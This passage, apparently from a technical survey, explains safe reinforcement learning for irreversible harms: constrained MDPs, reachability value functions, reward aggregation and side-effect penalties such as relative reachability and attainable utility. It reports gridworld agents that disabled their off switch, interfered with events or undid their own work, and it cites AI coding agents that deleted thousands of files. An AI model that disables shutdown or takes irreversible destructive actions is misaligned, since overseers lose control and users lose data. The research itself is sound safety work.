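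Logarithms turn the product of per-step survival chances into a sum. If the risk at a step is *p*, a cost of −ln(1 − *p*) adds up to minus the logarithm of the chance of survival, so the harm is additive on any one trajectory. But a CMDP averages costs over trajectories, and the average of logarithms can rank policies wrongly. For example, one policy might make the file certain to survive in half the runs and give it a 50 per cent chance in the other half. The file then survives 75 per cent of the time overall, and the average cost is 0.35. Another policy gives it a 72 per cent chance in every run, at an average cost of 0.33, so this policy looks safer although it loses the file more often.

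### Unknown losses and fatal trials

A better calculation doesn't help if nobody knows what the loss is worth. The option-value calculation assumed that the file was worth either 10 or nothing, with known odds. For a folder of old recordings that nobody has opened in years, the company may know neither the value nor the odds, and it can't find out after the deletion. The designer can only choose a cautious figure or have someone look at the folder before the agent acts.

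Irreversible harms also make learning harder. A reinforcement learning agent normally improves by trying things, and it can tolerate a bad result because it can make up for it later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward for ever, and nothing tells the agent which is which. An agent that tries one to find out can't switch afterwards, so it can't use what it learns.

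An earlier paper, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, lets the agent consult a mentor. At each step the agent sees a situation *x*ₜ and either takes an action *y*ₜ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding it throughout is then the product of these terms, even if the risks at different steps are related. The agent tries to minimise its *regret*, the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and its own:

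$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The agent never observes μ, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in a similar situation adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the situations, for some constant *L*.

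This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer, so advice about one section doesn't help in any other. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong there about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000, so after about 450,000 wrong guesses the chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

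The result is much better if the mentor follows a policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. The exact condition uses two standard measures of complexity, the VC and Littlestone dimensions. The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices and normally acts on its prediction, but it asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the predicted action. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each one. As the number of steps grows, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

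The same algorithm has the same guarantee if regret is defined as the difference between two sums instead of two products. So in this problem, the mentor and the similarity between situations make learning possible, not multiplying the chances of survival.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to an agent that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible moves. It compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier work compared the two only in states the agent had reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs as well as the mentor, because every action there is equally bad.

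The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound after a million steps is 10 per cent for *n* = 2, but 53 per cent for *n* = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do. A similarity measure that ignores backups would be dangerous for the file agent, because two files may have similar names and sizes although only one has a backup. The agent is also only as safe as its mentor, so asking doesn't help if the administrator would also have deleted the recordings.

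When no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for an agent that starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. This approach requires that doing nothing is safe, which is usually true for an agent that tidies folders but not for one driving a car on a motorway.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, apply a similar idea to agents built on language models. Their system blocks the next action if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't verify something it relies on, or if nobody has authorised a high-impact step. It then asks a question, runs one check or hands over to a person. They argue that current tests discourage such pauses, since some graders give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a credit card number. In 144 scenarios, their system blocked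 between 87.5 and 91 per cent of hazardous actions. That would be a good result for a recoverable harm such as slow servers, but a single miss can cause irreversible harm, and even at 91 per cent the chance of blocking all ten of ten independent hazardous actions is only 39 per cent.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

An agent that asked permission for every action would be useless, and most actions do no lasting harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that used Anthropic's models, and about 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A language model classified each action separately. If every action independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one.

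Several schemes from 2026 try to identify these actions in advance. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as reading a file. An action is *reversible* if another action cancels it exactly, and *compensable* if a further action makes the result acceptable at some cost, as when a correction follows a mistaken email. The rest are *irreversible*. The paper tests an agent whose user changes the instructions halfway through a job. The agent undoes its work back to the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions and continues from there. Over 144 runs of each method, this approach scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for starting again from scratch, and discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps instead of 11.4. The tools were simulated, and every change of instructions contradicted a compensable action, so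 the experiment supports the method for compensation but hardly tests it on irreversible loss.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. People first write down which actions undo which others and how much each remedy loses. The program then searches for a sequence that would undo the proposed action, gives it the score of its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. This score ignores the length of the sequence. If the scores were probabilities, ten steps at 0.9 each would all succeed only 35 per cent of the time. In tests with six models on three kinds of customer service, average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, while one lost 0.24 on retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the blocking prevented.

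The most detailed scheme is by Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*. It has five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Applied to the deleted file, the two sets of definitions give:

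| Circumstances of the deletion | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can restore a complete backup | reversible | R1, restorable |
| The agent can rebuild an acceptable copy at a known cost | compensable | R2, compensable |
| Only an administrator can restore the backup | unclear | R3, hard to recover |
| No copy exists | irreversible | R4, irreversible |

The action is the same in every row, so a label attached to the "delete" command can't be right in all of them. The cost has to depend on the state, which has to include whether a backup exists and who can use it. People also disagree about the labels. When one of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI, 75 ratings matched the draft list and 67 were stricter.

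Their experiments also show a weakness in defining reversibility as a return to an earlier state. In eight trials, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the agent's saved copy returned the file to its earlier state but did new harm, because it erased the colleague's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work in all four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both had changed the same line, it left the file alone.

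These classes describe what happens if a command works as intended. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a case where one didn't. A junction looks like a folder but links to another one, so a program that follows the link while deleting can destroy files elsewhere. A backup of the folder the agent meant to delete would not contain those files. Compensation can also come too late. The deletion reported by Tom's Hardware wiped out months of editing weeks before the release date, so even a perfect reconstruction might have missed that date.

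A practical precaution is to make the backup part of the action. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a saved copy makes a command count as restorable only if the system confirms the copy before running the command. When they made saving impossible in a test, the system withheld the edit every time. This precaution would move most of the file agent's deletions from R4 to R1, though it would use some storage. It wouldn't help with the leaked password, because the outsider would still know it.

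## Constraints on the worst moment instead of the total

A designer who penalizes an irreversible loss when it becomes inevitable has to know when that is, which may be well before anything has visibly gone wrong. Control engineers use *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* to find the states from which a system can still avoid danger. Researchers who apply this method to reinforcement learning usually measure harm by the worst moment of a trajectory instead of its total cost.

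Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, criticize expected totals for averaging the danger at one moment over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at all times, because a good average distance still allows a collision.

The limit averages costs both over the steps in a run and over runs. Suppose the cost at each step is the number of metres by which a car is too close to another vehicle. Being 1 metre too close ten times then gives the same total cost as being 10 metres too close once, although only the second may be a crash. Averaging over runs also lets safe runs offset dangerous ones. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) addresses the averaging over steps by limiting the average cost of each step separately, so that a low cost at one step can't offset a high cost at another.

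The maximum suits harms where only the peak matters, such as how far a server's temperature rises above a safe level. It also gives the right answer when the file agent scrambles the same document twice, since the larger of 10 and 10 is 10. But it isn't a better measure than the total in general, because it counts two slow nights as one and misses the leaked password, where neither half does harm alone.

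### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can slow down by at most 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

At 30 metres from the wall, the car can no longer avoid the crash. Even with full braking, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. If the only cost is for crashing, the car has incurred no cost so far and will incur none for those two seconds. At ten steps a second, that is 20 steps with zero cost after the crash has become certain.

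### The safety value function

To detect this, choose a function *h*(*s*) that is positive when state *s* breaks the safety rule and zero or negative when it doesn't. Its size shows how far the state is from the limit. The *safety value function* of a policy is the largest *h* on the trajectory that follows. The optimal version assumes that the agent keeps this largest value as low as it can:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V(s) = \min_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s).$$

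For the car, let *h* be minus the distance to the wall, where the distance becomes negative if the car passes through the wall. Then *V* is the stopping distance minus the current distance. At 50 metres *V* is −10, because the car can stop with 10 metres to spare. At 30 metres it is +10, because the car needs 10 metres more than it has.

If nothing is random, *V* satisfies a recursion, where *s*′ is the state that follows action *a*:

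$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a} V(s')\Big\}.$$

The worst cost from now on is the larger of the current cost and the worst later cost, and the agent can influence only the later one. The recursion for a total cost has the same form, except that it adds the two terms.

Suppose the file agent has a disk quota, and *h* is the number of gigabytes by which it is over the quota. It can be in four states:

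| State | Possible next states | *h* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle, Working | −30 | −30 |
| Working | Idle, Copying | −10 | −10 |
| Copying, with no way to interrupt | Over quota | −10 | 20 |
| Over quota | Over quota | 20 | 20 |

Applying the recursion repeatedly, starting from the values of *h*, until nothing changes gives *V*. "Over quota" stays at 20, and "Copying" rises to max(−10, 20) = 20. "Working" stays at max(−10, min(−30, 20)) = −10 because the agent can still go back to being idle, and "Idle" stays at −30. "Working" and "Copying" are both 10 gigabytes under the quota, but the agent can stay under it only from "Working".

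The *feasible set* contains the states where *V* is at most zero, meaning that some policy can avoid every violation from then on. Here these are "Idle" and "Working". For the car, they are all combinations of speed and distance that leave enough room to stop. Each policy also has its own feasible set, which may be smaller. A driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from the same speed. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, reverses the sign of *h* and describes the states outside the largest feasible set, from which failure is inevitable. Yu and colleagues point out that the recursion also works for budgets if *h* is minus the amount left.

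The recursion doesn't determine *V* by itself. For example, a value of −20 for "Idle" would also satisfy it. Learning algorithms therefore use a discounted version, which has only one solution:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a} V(s')\Big\}.$$

But discounting can make the agent miss distant violations here too. With γ = 0.9, the value of "Copying" falls from 20 to 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 20 = 17. The value falls further if the copy takes more steps to break the quota and *h* stays at −10 until then. Once the violation is 11 steps away, the value drops below zero, and the agent treats the state as feasible even though the violation is unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, this happens at 110 steps.

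### A total of zero also forbids every violation

An additive cost can express the same safety rule, since a CMDP with non-negative costs and a limit of zero allows no violations. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this to turn the rule "never visit an unsafe state" into a CMDP. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected total cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy is safe from there on. Discounting doesn't affect this, because a positive cost is still positive after discounting.

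The objection to averaging therefore applies only to limits above zero. A total cost can also be used to identify the car that can no longer avoid crashing. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for crashing, the discounted total from 30 metres is at least 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, whatever the driver does. From 50 metres, the lowest possible total is zero.

Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for costs such as battery use, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. In their view, using a positive limit for such a harm confuses the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, a typical limit is 25.

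Some designers have to accept a small probability of violation, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an additive cost for this case. For a run of *N* steps and a permitted probability δ, the cost is 1 − δ/*N* for an unsafe step and −δ/*N* for a safe one. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the average number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of having any is also at most δ. The constraint can be stricter than necessary. An agent that spends ten steps in danger in 1 per cent of runs averages 0.1 unsafe steps, so it violates the constraint for δ = 0.05 even though 99 per cent of its runs are safe.

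A limit of zero makes learning difficult. The cost can never be below the limit, so in the usual algorithms the penalty coefficient λ never falls. When Ganai and colleagues ran a standard algorithm of this type with a limit of zero, it had few violations but earned almost no reward.

Wagner and colleagues describe another failure, in constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO changes the policy in small steps. When no policy within reach meets the limit, it ignores the reward and cuts the cost as fast as possible. Suppose the file agent sometimes deletes the wrong file in a valuable folder. It could learn to work there safely, but avoiding the folder may reduce the cost faster, and CPO may then never make the agent more likely to open it. Their method instead requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward.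 They prove that, in finite problems, an idealised version of the method approaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

### What the worst moment still adds

The safety value function measures the margin before any violation occurs. The lowest total cost is zero whether the car is 41 metres from the wall or 400, but *V* is −1 in the first case and −360 in the second. A learner can use this difference before it has seen a crash, and a designer can require a few metres of margin in case the brakes are worse than expected.

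It also gives a map of doomed states. A zero-limit CMDP has no solution if the agent might start in even one doomed state, because then no policy meets the limit. Reachability methods apply the constraint only to starting states inside the feasible set, so a hopeless start doesn't remove the requirement to be safe elsewhere. A total cost calculated separately for each state could give the same boundary, as it does for the car, but not the distance to it from inside. (Reachability can also measure how many options an action destroys, which is a separate use.)

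For the doomed states, Yu and colleagues instead ignore the reward and minimize the worst future violation. At 30 metres, this means full braking. The car still crashes, but at 10 m/s instead of 20, with a quarter of the kinetic energy.

A weakness of this rule, as Ganai and colleagues point out, is that it ignores every violation smaller than the worst one. Suppose the file agent must choose between going 5 gigabytes over its quota for one step and staying 4 over forever. Under the worst-moment rule, it stays 4 over. If it minimised the total instead, it would choose the single larger violation for any γ above 0.2, so Ganai and colleagues minimise the total outside the feasible set. They prove that this brings the agent back into the feasible set whenever that is possible, provided there is no randomness and γ is close enough to 1.

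### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

The method of Yu and colleagues learns *V* and the policy together. It gives each state its own penalty coefficient, which grows very large in states where the agent can't satisfy the constraint.

They first tested it on a point moving along a line, whose position and speed had to stay between −5 and 5. With a maximum acceleration of 0.5, a point moving outwards at speed 2 needs a distance of 4 to stop, so it has to start braking by position 1. The boundary the method learned closely matched one calculated numerically. Numerical calculation becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 grid values per variable, this problem needs 10,000 cells, but a simulated drone with six variables needs 10¹².

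The next task was to fly such a drone around a circle that extended beyond the permitted altitudes. Over five runs, the reachability method learned to stay within the limits and follow the circle accurately where it could. A method with a hand-designed formula for certifying safety also avoided violations, but it only flew the drone sideways. Two other methods, one with a limit on the expected total cost and one with a fixed penalty, got higher returns by breaking the altitude limits. In three further tasks, where robots used distance sensors to avoid obstacles, the reachability method had the best safety record, and its returns were comparable to or better than those of the methods with hand-designed formulas.

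The theory assumes that nothing in the environment is random, and it covers only the trained agent. Early in training, the agent committed more violations because it explored the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it.

### When events are random

Suppose a state has a safety margin of 5, and a coin toss decides whether the agent commits a violation of size 2 or stays safe from then on. The worst moment is +2 in half the runs and −5 in the other half, so the average is −1.5. A constraint that requires this average to be at most zero would accept the state, even though half the runs break the safety rule. The margin that made *V* informative now offsets the violation in the average, which is another form of the averaging that Yu and colleagues object to.

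Insisting on safety in every run would avoid this, but it may leave no feasible states at all if a fault can always occur. Ganai and colleagues instead estimate the probability φ(*s*) that the agent will ever commit a violation. For a given policy,

$$\phi(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ breaks the rule} \\ \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the coin-toss example, φ is 0.5. φ is the same quantity as the undiscounted entry cost for an irreversible loss, so it is also an expected sum. Their reachability method uses an additive cost to measure harm. It estimates φ for a safest policy, weights the reward by 1 − φ and the discounted total cost by φ, and aims for a total cost of zero where safety is possible.

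They compared it with seven other safety methods on six simulated tasks, in which robots had to reach goals, fly or run within safety rules. It generally earned the highest reward of the safety methods with few or no violations. In a task with buttons to press and moving obstacles to avoid, the 2022 reachability method earned slightly more but had over three times as many violations.

The most informative test kept the estimate of φ but replaced the total cost with the worst violation, as in the 2022 method. The agent then accumulated very high costs. Ganai and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak learning signal, since reducing any violation other than the largest doesn't change the maximum. In these experiments, reachability was useful for deciding when to pursue the reward, but the total cost was a better measure of harm to learn from.

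Another option is to limit a high percentile of the worst violation. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) do this in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* for an agent that learns an uncertain model of its environment. In the coin-toss example, any percentile above the 50th is +2, so the agent would reject the state. During training, a second policy, optimized only for safety, takes over when the main policy's next action looks unsafe. Yu and colleagues report far fewer violations in training, with comparable returns.

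### Results from 2026

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, tested a new method on a braking problem much like the one above. The boundary it learned matched the true one except in parts of the state space the agent had rarely explored. In the main test, the car stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, and its task cost averaged 1.05 per cent above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its task cost was 39 per cent above the optimum. Three other methods with limits on expected totals each failed from at least one starting position.

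Their measure of risk is closer to a sum than to a maximum. If each state is either safe or unsafe, it equals the discounted entry cost, which is the average of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps before the first violation. When violations vary in size, later ones get less weight the worse the earlier ones were, so the measure is additive if the state includes the current weight. The measure is zero exactly when the agent will stay safe.

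The method also did well on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. In one driving task, its violation rate was 0.5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a standard method that adjusts λ, and its return was slightly higher (28.6 against 25.8). In another, it had the lowest violation rate, 4.5 per cent, but three other methods had higher returns. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the benchmark was built around limits on expected totals. A method designed to keep a total under a positive limit can succeed without eliminating violations, so its violation rate may partly reflect that goal.

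Inside the feasible set, a drone flying towards a pillar may be able to pass on the left or on the right, but not go straight ahead. Many algorithms choose actions from a bell curve around one value, and a curve that covers both routes also covers the collision between them. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action, so it can learn both routes. Inside the feasible set, the policy learns to favour high rewards among the actions that seem safe, and outside the set it learns to reduce the worst violation.

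The method achieved the best or nearly the best task performance in simulations of two drones and a fighter jet. It seldom classified an unsafe state as safe, and it had the lowest cost on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. A method that limits the expected total was less safe, and other reachability methods tended to be more cautious. But the agent learns *V* from data, so errors in *V* can still lead to violations, even though the problem it is trying to solve permits none.

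### Replacing the sum with other rules

The same kind of recursion can compute many summaries besides the sum and the maximum. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, adapt standard learning algorithms to any summary that a program can update one reward at a time with a fixed amount of memory. The program starts from an initial value at the end of the trajectory, works backwards, and may do a final calculation. For a mean, it keeps the count and the sum and then divides. Here are some of the rules they cover, without discounting, applied to two sequences of rewards:

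| Rule | Numbers to keep | Rewards 4, −6, 5 | Rewards 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | sum | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | count, sum | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | lowest | −6 | 1 |
| Maximum | highest | 5 | 1 |
| Range | highest, lowest | 11 | 0 |
| Variance | count, sum, sum of squares | 24.7 | 0 |

If harms are negative rewards, maximising the minimum reward makes the worst moment as mild as possible. The framework also covers the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's mean return by its standard deviation. It excludes the median, which a program can't calculate exactly without storing an unlimited number of rewards.

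Some of these rules, such as the mean, make it harder to find the best policy, even without randomness. Suppose the agent earns 0 on its first step and then chooses between a single reward of 10 and three rewards of 9. From the second step on, the single reward has the higher mean, 10 against 9. Including the first step, the three rewards have the higher mean, 6.75 against 5. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, so none exists here. The recursion still calculates the mean of any given policy correctly, but choosing the best future at each step may not give the best whole trajectory. With the minimum or maximum, including an earlier reward can't reverse which future is better.

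Random events cause a different problem, because the average worst violation in a run isn't the same as the largest average violation at any step. Suppose each of 100 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation of size 10. The average violation is 0.1 at every step, so the largest average is also 0.1. But 63 per cent of runs include at least one violation, so the average worst violation is 6.3. Tang and colleagues note that an early method from 2006 did not distinguish between these quantities. To calculate the average worst violation correctly, an algorithm generally has to track the distribution of possible outcomes instead of one average. Tang and colleagues leave a full study of whether such learning converges to later work.

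Their experiments show that changing the rule can greatly alter behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. In a portfolio simulation with 11 stock-market sectors, training directly on the Sharpe ratio gave an average ratio of 1.12 in testing, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The spread across the five runs was about 0.9, so this advantage is uncertain.

In a simulated Moon landing, an agent that maximised its lowest reward came down cautiously and crashed less often. One that maximised its highest reward fired its engines aggressively and risked hard landings. A third, which maximised the sum of its rewards minus their variance, stayed in the air until the mission ended. Good and bad landings both bring extreme rewards, so the agent reduced the variance by not landing.

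## Penalties for losing the ability to return

Suppose the company tells its file agent, "you should always be able to return to the state you started in". This instruction concerns what the agent could do, so the agent can comply without ever going back, as long as it keeps a way back open. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this *modal*, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary. A formula in linear temporal logic can require the agent to keep returning, but it can't require that returning stay possible, because it describes only what happens on a trajectory.

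In each of two offices, an agent deletes a file on the first night and then does nothing. An undo command would restore the file in the first office but has no effect in the second. The agent never uses the command, so its states and actions are the same in both offices, and any ordinary reward gives the same total. Yet the agent obeys the instruction in the first office and breaks it in the second. If the freed space is worth 0.5 and breaking the instruction carries a penalty of 1, deleting the file should rank above keeping it in the first office and below it in the second, but no single reward can produce both rankings. Adding a memory of past events wouldn't help, because the two histories are identical.

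Skalse and Abate define a *modal reward* as one that may depend on the state, the action and the transition probabilities of the whole environment, which they write as τ. They call a modal reward *vacuous* if a single ordinary reward can reproduce its ranking of policies under every τ. They prove in Theorem 3 that for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is vacuous. The first part is easy to prove, because once τ is fixed, the modal reward depends only on the state and action. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous". The two offices show that the instruction about returning isn't vacuous.

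Skalse and Abate think the first half isn't enough. To write the matching reward, a designer would have to list every state from which the agent can still reach the start, but reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped. This argument is convincing for a robot in an unfamiliar building, but less so for an agent whose every action is a documented command, since the company can look up which commands it can undo.

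The list also doesn't have to be written by hand. Skalse and Abate sketch a learner that estimates how easily it could get back from each state while it learns its main task, and calculates the modal reward from those estimates. They expect it to find the best policy in small problems, but leave proving and testing this to later work. The theorem rules out a single fixed reward for all environments, but it still allows a single fixed rule that calculates a reward for each environment.

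### Counting the states an action puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose rules of this kind for *side effects*, meaning damage that the task doesn't require and the designer didn't think to penalise. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures how far the agent's state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty.

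Their measures of deviation start from the *reachability* of a state *y* from a state *x*:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N}\big],$$

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, and γᵣ is a discount factor for delay. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ = 1, only the chance of ever arriving matters.

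The simplest measure is *unreachability*, 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), which is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all states *x* in the set of states *S*:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Krakovna and colleagues calculate an example with two vases, and two files without backups work in the same way. The baseline is the state with both files, and γᵣ is 1:

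| Files left | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | all four | 0 | 0 |
| A only | A only, neither | 1 | 0.5 |
| B only | B only, neither | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | neither | 1 | 0.75 |

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum with the first deletion, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the second file. Relative reachability also penalizes the second deletion, but only half as much as the first. Losing *k* files makes a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the states unreachable. The penalty is therefore above 0.99 after seven losses, and if the company has a hundred files, the other 93 add less than 0.01 in total. A designer who thinks losing a hundred files is a hundred times as bad as losing one would need to weight the states differently. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback.

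*Attainable utility*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions in place of states. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the highest total of the *i*-th auxiliary reward that the agent could earn after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

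The auxiliary rewards don't have to include what the designer really wants. Breaking an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer forgot to write down. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough.

The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than it could after a shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from doing so. In one set of tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, whether it used relative reachability or attainable utility, and left it alone when gains counted too. But counting gains also discourages useful changes. For example, it might penalize the file agent for making the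 first backup of an important file, since the backup opens up new options.

### What to compare the agent's state with

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The *starting state* is the world as the agent found it. The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The *stepwise inaction* baseline, a variant of one from Turner and colleagues, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of only its last action.

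Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulations on a board of squares. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. If the penalty is measured from the starting state, the agent is penalized for this loss, so it takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. They call this *interference*.

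In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase is a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the agent can be penalized for it at every later step. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

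In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can never be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to a place where it can still be moved. Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum for both, and the agent takes the shorter route.

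Here is what went wrong with each combination:

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | blind to magnitude | blind to magnitude; offsetting if discounted | blind to magnitude |
| Relative reachability | interference | offsetting, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | nothing |
| Attainable utility | interference | offsetting, though less reliably when counting only losses | nothing |

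Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so these worlds mainly show the harm a badly designed penalty can cause. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect that would otherwise occur.

Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in five gridworlds. Their full method passed every test, but altered versions failed. The agent interfered when the baseline was the starting state, offset its own work when the baseline was inaction, and disabled the off switch when the penalty counted only losses. Relative reachability failed two of the tests, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with their baseline and with gains included. The choice of baseline and the treatment of gains therefore seem to matter more than whether the penalty counts states or rewards.

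The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is to compare *inaction rollouts*. These simulate what would happen from the agent's state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing more.

Even this isn't always enough. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. The broken vase is then the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, the vase is intact,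 so the agent has a reason to protect it.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. If the agent earns reward for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than for lifting it off the belt, it has no reason to put the vase back. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that timing matters. Undoing a temporary mess quickly is usually good, but people may have made plans around a change that happened long ago. The file agent had this problem on a small scale when restoring its saved copy would have erased a colleague's later edits.

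"Doing nothing" can also be a poor default. A self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash, so spilling coffee over the passengers adds no penalty relative to that default. Staying on the road would be a better default, but someone has to work out the equivalent for every task.

### What stays additive

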